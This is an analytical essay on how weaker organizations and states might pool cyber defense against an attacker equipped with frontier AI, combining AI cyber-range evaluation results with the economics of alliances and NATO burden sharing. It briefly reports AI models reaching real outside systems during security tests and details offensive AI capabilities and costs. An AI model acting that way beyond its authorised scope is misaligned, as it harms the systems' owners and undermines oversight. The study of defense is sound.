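# Pooled and collective defense among weaker actors against a stronger AI-equipped one

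## What is pooled defense, and whom is it meant to stop?

Pooled defense, or collective defense, means that several actors combine money, information, tools or repairs against a threat that each would struggle to meet alone. States have long done this through military alliances. Since the late 1990s, banks, power companies and public agencies have also done it on computer networks, mostly by warning one another of attacks. A few companies now build AI models that can break into a reasonably well-protected company network without human help, and whoever controls such a model has an advantage over almost everyone else. A town water utility, a small bank or a government with no AI industry of its own would probably lose if it faced such an attacker alone. Together, such organizations have more staff, money and knowledge of their own systems than most attackers do, but they need a way to combine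 them.

### The leader and the weaker actors

The leader in such a contest is the participant with the strongest AI capability, and it may be a hostile state. According to *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. This case is weak evidence on its own, because Booz Allen is relaying a report and argues in the same document for a faster American build-up in cyber offense and defense.

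A company that builds the models can also be the leader, and it can do harm without meaning to. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security tests (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

Criminal groups rarely have the best AI model, but they need only a better one than their victim has. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, summarized the agency's explanation that attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap downloadable models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency added that none of the weaknesses the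 attackers exploited was new. Pooled defense therefore has to stop many ordinary attacks that are now faster and cheaper to carry out, and only a small part of what it faces comes from frontier models.

The weaker actors range from community banks to smaller states. When OpenAI announced $1 billion of subsidized access to its security tools, it aimed the program at water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source software maintainers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. Many such organizations have no security budget. Smaller states are included because most of them don't control a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at a given date.

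### A flaw in a shared library

One example can introduce most of the vocabulary of pooled defense. Suppose two volunteers look after a library, a ready-made piece of code that other programs build in, and a thousand firms use it in their products. The volunteers are the library's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. A researcher discovers that a certain kind of damaged file can make the library give a stranger control of a computer. This flaw is called a vulnerability. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw to attack, and a patch is a change to the code that removes it.

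The patch is a public good, meaning that everyone can use it once it exists, whether or not they paid for it, and one firm's use leaves just as much for the other 999. This also makes it hard to fund. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thorough search of the library for such flaws costs $60,000 and that each firm expects to lose $500 from attacks through the library. Together the firms stand to lose $500,000, more than eight times the price of the search, but no single firm will spend $60,000 to save $500. If 120 firms put in $500 each, they would cover the bill, but each would still have done better to keep its money and install the patch anyway. Enjoying a public good while contributing little or nothing to it is called free-riding, and firms can do it without bad will, simply by acting in their own financial interest.

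A patch protects users only after they install it. Until then, publishing it can put them at greater risk, because attackers can use the change to find the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Researchers who find flaws try to shorten this interval through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maintainers privately and publish only after an agreed time or once a patch exists.

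### Four forms of pooling

Alliances are the oldest form of pooled defense. Members promise to help one another if someone attacks, which may discourage the attack. NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states, is the best-known example, and its members also cooperate on cyber defense.

Threat-sharing centers pool information. An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, is a membership body that passes warnings among organizations in one sector, so a bank that spots a new kind of attack in the morning can alert its competitors by the afternoon. Many countries and large organizations also have a team that responds to security incidents, called a CERT or CSIRT, and these teams exchange warnings across borders.

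Free security tools let defenders pool engineering effort, because one organization pays to build a program that checks software for flaws and anyone may then run it. The most ambitious of these programs, called cyber reasoning systems, find vulnerabilities and write patches without human help. Copying a tool costs almost nothing, but running it and acting on what it finds takes staff that a village council may not have.

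Defenders pool repairs when they share patches, as in the library example. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a recent large-scale case. In spring 2026 the company gave early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to major technology, cybersecurity and financial firms, to the Linux Foundation, and to 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software. The purpose, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, was to secure the most important software before comparable tools became more widely available. Only these participants could use the model, but a repair to widely used software can reach everyone who runs it.

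All four carry transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, bargaining with and monitoring them, and enforcing agreements. They differ in how contributions combine. Soldiers' numbers add up, a single excellent patch can serve everybody, and one neglected computer can let an intruder into a network that everyone else has secured.

### How strong the attacking side is

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how well models can attack on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan an attack, carry out many steps in sequence and recover when one fails. Its benchmark in spring 2026 was The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network. The testers had planted a route into it. A full attack took 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April, Claude Mythos Preview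 became the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

The institute then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its designers followed many standard defensive practices, had experts review the security design, and left no deliberate way in. The work took five months, and the institute expected the range to last. On December 1, 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, although AISI said that more time or different prompting might have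 changed that.

The price matters as much as the success rate. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price, someone attacking a thousand such networks would spend around $168,000 on the model, roughly the annual cost of one security engineer in a rich country. If the thousand owners defended their networks separately, each would have to hire at least one engineer.

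Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives a full account of the test's limits, which AISI set out. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse or limit help with hacking, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with the released version. But a leader that owns the model can switch off the safeguards too, so a test without them is the relevant one for pooled defense.

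A more serious limit is that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team that watched the network and responded, so the runs give no evidence on whether the models could have escaped notice, kept their access or done lasting damage. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker with a first foothold would, so the test is better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

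It is harder to tell whether other conditions helped or hindered the models. They had no internet access, which would have hampered a real attacker. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways to break in but also less network to get through. AISI treats the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

A separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular suggests the upper limit of what GPT-6 Astra could do. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model had success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "elite" class. The best-protected targets still held, at least against GPT-6 Astra, but few of the weaker actors are nearly as well protected.

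### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so how far these models lag behind the frontier matters to both attackers and defenders. Defenders who cannot get or do not trust a leader's model can fall back on an open one. Attackers can also use open models, and no developer can monitor that use or withdraw the model once they have downloaded it.

The latest estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills comes from the research group Epoch AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 16, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on the group's cyber index, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of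 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older, but on longer simulated attacks it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The two groups used different tests, so the later estimate does not show that the gap has widened again.

Open models seem to lag the proprietary frontier by more in attack skill than in general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on December 3 that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier in general ability and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) reported that AISI and its American counterpart jointly assessed an earlier Kimi model, K3, in July. It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models.

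Being half a year behind can make the difference between failure and success. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded on Zero Energy, while its GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, never failed. A group of defenders that relies on open-weight models may thus face an attacker who can do things that the group's own tools cannot do at all. Money is less of an obstacle. AISI put the cost of a long simulated attack at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models, against about $85 with the older closed models it used for comparison.

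### What would count as success

The weaker actors need to hold out against the leader, not match its capability. They hold out if attacks fail, use more of the attacker's resources than they gain, or do damage that the victims can repair before it becomes serious. A coalition could manage this with worse models than the leader's because it has advantages that an attacker lacks: the right to inspect and change its own systems, early warning from members the attacker has already targeted, and fixes that one member makes and all install. The Zero Energy range left out most of these. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run there lasted more than 15 hours, and a team that noticed the intruder in that time might have cut it off. No one has published a run on that range with defenders present, so there is reason to expect that defense can work, but this has not been demonstrated.

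Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result. Part of the reason is that a hospital harms itself if its defensive software shuts down the wrong machine, while an attacker loses little if its software crashes a victim's machine. Martin noted that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC reported a marked rise two months later.

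The lag of open-weight models behind the strongest closed ones gives defenders a rough deadline. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the closed models may find and repair flaws before similar attacking ability becomes available to everyone without safeguards. On the October estimate, defenders have six or seven months to find the flaws, write the patches and get the slowest members of the group to install them. This deadline applies only to attackers who must wait for open-weight models, because a hostile actor at the frontier has the capability from the first day and defenders can rely only on the protections they already have in place.

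## When can many weak defenders equal one strong attacker?

Whether a coalition can hold out depends on how its members' efforts combine. A hundred towns that each put $10,000 into a common fund have a million dollars to spend. If those towns connect their computer networks, an intruder may only need to break into the most careless one. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules for how individual contributions combine into shared protection, and all three apply to defending computer networks.

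### Sum, minimum and maximum

Suppose n members contribute efforts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and F is the protection they get. Under the additive rule, F = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Money works this way, since a dollar from a small member buys as much security work as a dollar from a large one. Under the weakest-link rule, F = min(x₁, …, xₙ), which fits keeping every entrance to a shared network closed. Under the best-shot rule, F = max(x₁, …, xₙ), which fits finding a flaw and publishing the fix, because once one member has done it well, a worse fix adds nothing. A single repair can involve all three rules. Members pay for the search together, one researcher finds the flaw, and the shared network is safe only when the last member has installed the patch.

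The rule also affects who does the work. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian gives each member i a value vᵢ for a working system and a cost cᵢ for each unit of effort xᵢ. The member's payoff is P(F)·vᵢ − cᵢ·xᵢ, where P(F) is the probability that the system works. A self-interested member adds effort until the next unit would cost more than the expected value it adds.

Suppose P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), so that each extra unit of effort removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. A member acting alone then stops adding effort when the risk of failure has fallen to c/v. In an invented example, a bank that values the system at 20 times the cost of a unit of effort would stop at a 5% risk, and a village council that values it at 5 times that cost would stop at 20%.

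| Rule | Risk if each acts for itself | Best risk for the two together |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5% (the bank does everything) | 4% |
| Weakest-link | 20% (the bank stops when the council does) | 8% |
| Best-shot | 5% (the bank does everything) | 4% |

Under the additive and best-shot rules, the council free-rides completely because the bank has already brought the risk below the level at which the council would have stopped spending. Under the weakest-link rule, the bank can't make up for weak defense by the council. Even the best joint outcome is worse than under the other two rules, since both members must spend on every improvement.

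Adding members causes the most trouble under the additive rule. A hundred identical banks would still stop at a 5% risk, because each is content once the group's total protection reaches what it would have bought alone. Counting the benefit to all hundred, they should continue until the risk is 0.05%. Identical members under the weakest-link rule don't have this problem, because a member who slacks also lowers its own protection. They can still get stuck at a low level of protection, where nobody gains by doing more than the rest, but Varian thought they would probably settle on the outcome they all prefer. If members' costs differ, a larger additive coalition is more reliable because it is likelier to include someone who can do the work very cheaply, while a larger weakest-link coalition is less reliable because it is likelier to include someone who finds the work very expensive.

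Experiments support the ranking. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989), people contributed one after another. They free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, as the theory predicts.

Free-riding on a best-shot good does little harm if one member values the good enough to pay for all of it. No firm in the software library example did, because the search cost far more than any one of them stood to lose. Varian's remedies for underinvestment also depend on how the members' efforts combine. Under the additive rule, the member who can prevent failure at the lowest cost will make the right amount of effort if fined an amount equal to the others' losses. Under the weakest-link rule, any member whose effort falls below a set standard has to be liable.

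### Twenty watchers and a hundred doors

Suppose twenty members each have a 5% chance of noticing an attack on the group, and whoever notices it warns the rest. If their chances are independent, all twenty miss the attack with probability 0.95^20, or 36%, so at least one notices 64% of the time. With fifty-nine members, at least one notices 95% of the time. The additive rule applies here too, and the curve is the same as in the bank example, because each new member removes 5% of the remaining chance of a miss.

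If all twenty use the same detector on the same data, either all of them notice the attack or none does, so the chance that at least one notices stays at 5%. Detection has changed from an additive good to a best-shot good, which depends only on the best defender, and all the defenders are equally weak.

Most real groups would fall somewhere between these two cases. Suppose one attack in ten leaves a trace that a common type of detector can pick up, and each member notices half of those attacks and none of the others. Each member still has a 5% chance on average of noticing an attack, but twenty members together notice only about 10% of attacks, and a thousand would do no better. Independence is therefore a strong assumption, and a coalition has little reason to make it if its members buy from the same supplier or rely on the same AI model. Software maintainers face the same problem when several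 people using similar AI tools report the same bug, because those reports are not independent.

Members can also undo the benefit by watching less carefully because others are watching. If each of twenty members' chance of noticing fell from 5% to 2%, the group's would fall from 64% to 33%. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that free-riding can even make a system with more backup less reliable than one with less. In this example, each member's chance would have to fall much further, below 0.26%, before the twenty did worse than one member with a 5% chance.

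The arithmetic reverses when the group is only as secure as its weakest member. If a hundred linked members each have an independent 99% chance of keeping intruders out, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For the group to hold 95% of the time, each member would need to be 99.95% secure. Independence makes the result look worse here, because if all the members ran the same software and the only danger was a single flaw in it, they would all hold 99% of the time. An average of one member in the hundred is breached in either case, but independent defenses have frequent small breaches, while identical ones have a rare breach that hits everyone at once.

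### An attacker who chooses

Both calculations treat an attack as a matter of luck, but attackers choose their targets. If one of the hundred members is only 80% secure, an attacker with one attempt will pick that member, and the chance of getting in rises from 1% to 20%.

Deck, Foster and Song (2012), in *Alliances in Defense against an Opportunistic Opponent*, analyzed an attacker that sees how well two targets have defended themselves and then puts all its resources into one attack. The attacker should choose the weaker target, so two separate defenders end up in an arms race to be the harder one to attack. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, argues that this leads companies to spend too much on private protection, some of which only diverts attackers to other companies, and too little on shared warnings, which would help everyone. Bono bases this on standard reasoning about public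 goods and has not derived it formally for many defenders.

Economists who study contests have long had difficulty explaining why anyone forms an alliance. Konrad and Kovenock (2009), in *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints*, attribute the difficulty to free-riding among allies and the prospect of a quarrel between them afterwards. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Brothers in arms*, worked out a simple case in which two allies compete with a lone player for a prize worth V, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the allies would split the prize evenly, they put in V/9 of effort between them and the loner puts in 2V/9, so the allies win a third of the time. Each ally expects a net gain of V/9, the same as if all three players competed separately, while the loner's expected gain rises from V/9 to 4V/9. If the allies would have to fight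 each other for the prize, they put in V/25 between them against the loner's 4V/25 and win a fifth of the time.

Defenders can escape part of this puzzle because they usually have no prize to divide. When a coalition keeps an attacker out, each member keeps its whole network. If each ally valued victory at the full V, the same formulas would give a joint effort of V/4 on each side and an even contest. The allies would still free-ride, as Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser argued about military alliances in 1966, and two allies together would exert only as much effort as one would alone.

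Allies also free-rode less than the theory predicts when Ke and colleagues had students play the contest for a prize of 450 points. If the allies were to share the prize evenly, the theory predicted that they would jointly spend about 11% of its value and the loner 22%. In the later rounds, the allies spent about 33% and the loner about 31%, which gave the two sides nearly equal chances of winning. The allies did not spend less when they expected to fight each other over the prize. But the players were anonymous and played for an average of 14 euros, and people, including the loners here, tend to overspend in such games, so the experiment is weak evidence of how security budgets would respond.

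Konrad and Kovenock resolve the puzzle another way, by showing that limited budgets of intermediate size can make an alliance worthwhile. A likely reason is that a member is less able to free-ride when it knows its partner cannot carry the fight alone. Many weaker actors in cyber defense are in that position.

An alliance can help both members even when neither gains anything from the other's success. Kovenock and Roberson (2008), in *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances*, studied a game in which one attacker fights two allies on separate fronts. On each front, both sides divide their forces among many battlefields, and the larger force wins each battlefield. Suppose the attacker has 100 units, the stronger ally 60 and the weaker ally 5, and the two fronts are equally valuable. The attacker's best plan is to send 78 units against the stronger ally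 and 22 against the weaker. If the stronger ally gives 5 units to the weaker, the attacker's best plan changes to 70 and 30. The weaker ally's expected share of its front rises from 11.2% to 16.7%. The stronger ally's share also rises slightly, from 38.7% to 39.2%, because it now faces fewer troops.

Kovenock and Roberson suggested that their model might help explain why the United States gave the Soviet Union between $9 billion and $11 billion in aid during the Second World War with little expectation of repayment. In the model, however, such a gift benefits the giver only under narrow conditions. When the fronts are equally valuable and the attacker can outnumber each ally, the giver must start with nearly six times the receiver's force. The attacker must also see the gift before dividing its forces.

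The bigger obstacle in cyber defense is the assumption that the attacker's force is fixed. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025), the supply of trained people limited the number of attacks before advanced AI, while vulnerable targets were plentiful. In the British test, the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168. An attacker who can run another copy of a model at that price doesn't have to leave one front to attack another, so a defender that gives resources to another defender simply loses them.

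Varian's paper gives a more general condition for when a defender can hold out. Suppose the outcome depends on the difference between the defender's effort and the attacker's. Each unit of effort costs the defender c and the attacker d, and the defender gains v if the system survives, while the attacker gains w if it fails. If c/v is smaller than d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort to deter it. Otherwise the defender has to make as much effort as it can, and the attacker keeps attacking.

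Suppose a hundred members each value their common system at 5 times the cost of a unit of effort, and the attacker's gain is 100 times its own unit cost. One member alone is far too weak. A coalition that acts as one body can count the value to all its members, 500 times the unit cost, and the attacker gives up. If the members decide separately, their total effort is only what a single member would have chosen, so having more members doesn't help. If AI then cuts the attacker's unit cost to a tenth and leaves the defenders' unchanged, the attacker's ratio rises to 1,000 and even the united coalition is too weak. The united coalition can also be too weak if one breach exposes all hundred members, because the attacker's gain then grows with the size of the coalition.

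### When both sides invest more

AI lowers costs for both sides, so attackers and defenders may both search much harder for flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked who benefits when that happens. In their model a system has N vulnerabilities, the attacker's effort A and the defender's effort D each find that many at random, and a flaw that both sides find is no use to the attacker because the defender will fix it. The expected number of usable flaws is

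min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

When an attacker and a defender put equal effort into searching a system with ten flaws, and each finds two at random, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average. That average rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, because it finds flaws the defender missed, and later helps the defender, because fewer flaws are left for it to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a defender with enough troops can eventually cover the whole front. They doubted that it would hold for missile defense, because each interceptor may miss and a ship probably cannot surround itself with a complete barrier of interceptors.

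The model treats everyone with an interest in fixing the system as a single defender, so it assumes that defenders pool their findings, which real defenders have to organize. Suppose the attacker finds five of the system's ten flaws and ten defenders find one each. A defender who works alone faces 4.5 usable flaws on average. If the ten search at random and share what they find, some find the same flaws, and the attacker is left with about 1.7 on average. If they divide the system so that no two find the same flaw, the attacker is left with none.

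Defenders benefit from finding the same vulnerabilities as the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that automated tools might make the two sides' discoveries more alike, which would favor defense. A coalition therefore has some reason to run the same kind of model as its attacker, although its members should point it at different parts of the software to avoid duplicating each other's work.

Later writers accept the mechanism but offer less support for the conclusion that defenders will reach the favorable stage. Murphy and Stone object that the argument assumes defenders will invest. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. Attackers can still use a flaw that others have found and fixed against firms that haven't installed the update. Garfinkel and Dafoe's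 calculation also leaves out new flaws, though they said that in the long run defenders must find flaws faster than new ones appear.

Bono's model raises a different doubt. In it, an attacker's spending on AI both strengthens attacks and wears down the defender's installed defenses. A defender who spends more gives the attacker more to wear down, which makes the attacker's next unit of effort more effective relative to the defender's. This is less reassuring than Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which defense wins after a turning point. But Garfinkel and Dafoe count the flaws in a fixed piece of software, which a defender can remove for good, while Bono describes methods of detection, which an attacker can learn to evade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats how to steer the balance toward safety as an open question. No one in this literature has measured where real defenders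 stand on Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve.

### Conditions for pooling to work

A coalition needs varied detectors more than it needs many members. If the twenty watchers use two independent kinds of detector, their joint chance of noticing an attack is just under 10%, and with five kinds it is 23%. Adding ten members who run a detector the group already has would not raise that chance, so the money is better spent paying one existing member to run a different kind.

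What one member finds must be useful to the others. In Bono's model, if a warning from one part of a defender's systems fully informs detection in every other part, having many places to attack gives an attacker no advantage. If warnings do not carry over and the defender has to spread its effort thinner as it grows, protection at each point shrinks toward zero. Bono argues that the same logic applies to separate organizations but does not demonstrate it. Patches should meet this condition better than warnings, because an attacker can make an old warning useless by changing its methods, while a flaw that a member has removed stays removed.

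The coalition must also have few weak members, or at least keep them apart. Suppose a breach of any member exposes everyone connected to it. If the hundred members, each 99% secure, share a single network, there is a 63% chance that all of them are exposed, or 63 members on average. If they are split into ten separate networks of ten, the average is fewer than 10. Members of separate networks can still exchange warnings and patches, but the channel that delivers the patches also connects them. In a supply-chain attack such as the one on the software company SolarWinds, the intruder breaks into a supplier and reaches its customers automatically. Bono notes that shared warnings cannot stop that first spread and can only help the customers detect what the intruder does next.

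## Why do alliance members contribute too little?

Members of a coalition still have to pay for it, even if their detectors are varied and none of them is careless. Military alliances have the longest record of how members divide such costs. In the early 1960s, NATO's European members were closer to the Soviet Union than the United States was and less able to defend themselves alone, yet most of them spent a smaller share of their income on defense. The allies also kept fewer divisions than they had declared necessary. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser 1966) explained both facts by national self-interest, without assuming that Americans were more generous or Europeans less responsible.

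### Where each member stops paying

Deterrence is close to a public good, because a force that deters an attack on one ally can often deter an attack on another at little extra cost. The additive rule applies, so members share the total defense, Q. Each member stops buying when its marginal benefit, the value to it of one more unit, falls to the unit's cost, regardless of how much its allies would gain from more. The group would do best to keep buying until the sum of all members' marginal benefits falls to that cost.

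Suppose four members value protection at 10, 3, 2 and 1. A member with value v gains v·ln(Q) from a total of Q units, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each further unit is worth less than the one before. The marginal benefit is v/Q and each unit costs 1, so members acting alone would buy 10, 3, 2 and 1 units.

If they pool these 16 units, the largest member values one more unit at 10/16, or about 0.63, which is less than its cost of 1. The smaller members value it even less, so all four cut back. The largest stops cutting when the total falls to 10 units, where its marginal benefit is 1 again. At that total, the others value another unit at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so they buy none. The largest member therefore pays for all 10 units but gets only about 63% of the benefit. The best total for the group is 16, where the members' combined marginal benefit, (10 + 3 + 2 + 1)/Q, equals 1.

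Economists call the prediction that large members will pay for small members' defense the exploitation hypothesis. Appeals to duty do little to change this pattern. If the second member bought one unit out of a sense of fairness, the largest would buy nine instead of ten, and the total would stay at ten.

Olson and Zeckhauser proposed sharing the cost of each additional unit. Suppose the largest member keeps paying for its ten units, and all four members split the cost of every further unit in proportion to how much they value protection. A member with value v gains v/Q from an extra unit and pays v/16 for it, so all four want to stop at a total of 16 units, and all end up better off.

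| Value placed on protection | Net gain at 10 units | Payment toward 6 more units | Net gain at 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.0 | 3.75 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 1.125 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 0.75 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.375 | 2.4 |

The difficulty is that nobody can observe these values, and a member that understates its own gets a smaller bill.

The example exaggerates the imbalance because it leaves out income effects. Free protection works like extra income, and a government may spend part of it on more defense. Olson and Zeckhauser showed that the imbalance shrinks but does not disappear. Suppose two countries differ only in size, and the larger has twice the population and income of the smaller and supplies exactly twice as much defense. Both benefit from the same total, but one more unit is worth twice as much to the larger country. The price is the same for both, so either the larger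 will want to buy more or the smaller will want to buy less.

Extreme danger is an exception, because a government may then put everything it saves through its allies' contributions back into defense. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while American mobilization added more to the Allied side each year. The alliance still buys too little defense in such times, but the largest member need not bear an unfair share of the burden.

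### The evidence from the 1960s

If the theory is right, members with larger economies should spend a larger share of national income on defense. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0%, Britain 7.0% and France 6.7%, against 3.3% for Denmark and 1.7% for Luxembourg. But Turkey, with only the tenth-largest economy of the fourteen members compared, spent 5.8%, and Portugal, with the thirteenth-largest, spent 7.7%.

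Olson and Zeckhauser ranked the members by the size of their economies and by the share of income they spent on defense. The rank correlation was 0.490, where 1 means the two orders match and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was statistically significant, and it did not arise simply because larger members were richer per head. It was only moderate, in large part because of Portugal, which was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Without Portugal, the correlation is about 0.73.

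NATO's common depots and pipelines provided a second test, because the allies paid for them by negotiated percentages, so each paid part of the cost of any addition. Here the pattern reversed, and smaller members spent a larger share of their income than bigger ones did (rank correlation −0.538). In the 1960 figures, the United States accounted for about 63% of the allies' combined national income and 74% of their military spending, but it paid 37% of the infrastructure bill.

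This reversal is better evidence for the theory than the first test, since a general American readiness to pay more could not explain it. But smaller members also had private reasons to pay, so it does not isolate the effect of cost-sharing. The depots and pipelines were in continental Europe, eventually became the host countries' property and brought them foreign currency.

### When defense also yields private benefits

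Much military spending benefits the country that pays for it more than its allies, as Portugal's spending on its army in Angola did. Todd Sandler built the main amendment to the 1966 theory on this point. In his joint-product model, one defense budget produces several outputs. *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) distinguishes deterrence, which all allies share, from protection during a war, which they share only in part because troops guarding one stretch of border cannot guard another. A third output benefits only the country that pays, as when Britain fought terrorism in Northern Ireland.

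How far members undercontribute depends on the share of the total benefit that a provider can withhold from others. If that share is high, a small country has to pay for what it wants and cannot rely on a large one. Burdens then follow benefits more closely, and the alliance wastes less.

Sandler and Murdoch used this to explain why the pattern of 1964 faded. Until 1966 NATO relied on the threat of massive American nuclear retaliation, which protected every ally alike. In 1967 it adopted flexible response, a doctrine of meeting an attack with conventional forces first and escalating if necessary. Nuclear and conventional forces then had to work together, and an ally that neglected its army became a weak point that might draw an attack. Oneal (1990), in *The theory of collective action and burden sharing in NATO*, also found that the link between size and burden had declined to insignificance,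 but attributed this to the private aims of Greece, Turkey and Portugal and to growing cooperation among the other Europeans. Oneal still thought that NATO produced a fairly pure public good.

Sandler and Murdoch found no evidence that large NATO allies bore a disproportionate share of the defense burden for small ones between 1990 and 1999, but they expected the problem to return. They also judged that the Baltic states had little to offer NATO and were unlikely to join. All three joined in 2004, and their defense spending as a share of GDP is now among the highest in the alliance.

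### How much free-riding, and was it a bargain?

Later researchers have asked more narrowly whether a member cuts its budget when its allies raise theirs. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis (2024), in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, studied 27 allies, with data up to 2021, and gave more weight to allies whose capitals were close together. A lasting 1% rise in the other allies' spending led a member to cut its own by a cumulative 0.21% to 0.31% over fifteen years. The cut in the first year was much smaller, which suggests that governments free-ride slowly because budgets change slowly. The finding held when the researchers left out the United States and when they took Russian spending into account.

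If a country spends $10 billion and its allies together spend $1 trillion, the country eventually cuts $21 million to $31 million when the allies add $10 billion. This is free-riding, but far less than in the four-member example, where smaller members cut all their spending. Free-riding also varies by type of spending. In *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, George and Sandler (2024) found that from 1991 to 2022 it was greatest for equipment, smaller for operations and maintenance, and smaller still for personnel. Two plausible reasons are that an ally's missile batteries can replace a country's own more easily than an ally's soldiers can, and that soldiers' wages are spent at home.

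In *Do Allies Really Free Ride?*, Alexander Lanoszka (2015) disputes the label "free riding", arguing that a government would be reckless to leave its survival to others, since allies often break their promises. In the late 1950s, West Germany, France and Italy entered a joint project to develop nuclear weapons, partly because they doubted American guarantees. The United States did not want such weapons to spread and pressed its allies to give them up. On this view, European spending was low partly because of a bargain in which the allies accepted American protection and went without the one weapon that could have made them independent. After 1991, they spent little because they saw little threat.

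The bargain explains why West Germany had no nuclear weapons, but it is less helpful in explaining why the allies missed targets for the tanks and divisions that Washington wanted them to have. Lanoszka's explanation is that the Soviet Union would probably have matched a European conventional build-up. Low threat is also hard to separate from free-riding as an explanation, since a country may feel safe because a strong ally protects it. However, Lanoszka pointed out in 2015 that Poland and the Baltic states were arming against Russia even though they had every incentive to leave the work to the United States, and their later budgets support his point.

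### What exhortation failed to do

American presidents have complained about allied spending since Eisenhower, who said in 1959 that the Europeans were close to "making a sucker out of Uncle Sam". Logan (2023) calculated in *Uncle Sucker* that since about 1960 the United States had on average produced 36% of the combined economic output of itself and its treaty allies worldwide, but paid for more than 61% of the group's defense spending. Becker, Kreps and colleagues (2024) compared presidential statements with NATO budgets in *Transatlantic Shakedown* and concluded that criticizing allies was "at best ineffective".

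Olson and Zeckhauser had predicted that a small ally would contribute little because doing so suits its interests, and that a large ally could not easily threaten to leave, because it would lose more by leaving than the small one would. Logan, who wants the United States to do less for its allies, argues that only doubt about the American commitment makes them pay. The one success he describes in the 1970s fits this argument. In 1974 Congress threatened to withdraw troops from Europe unless the allies covered more of the cost of stationing them, and West Germany agreed to buy more American goods.

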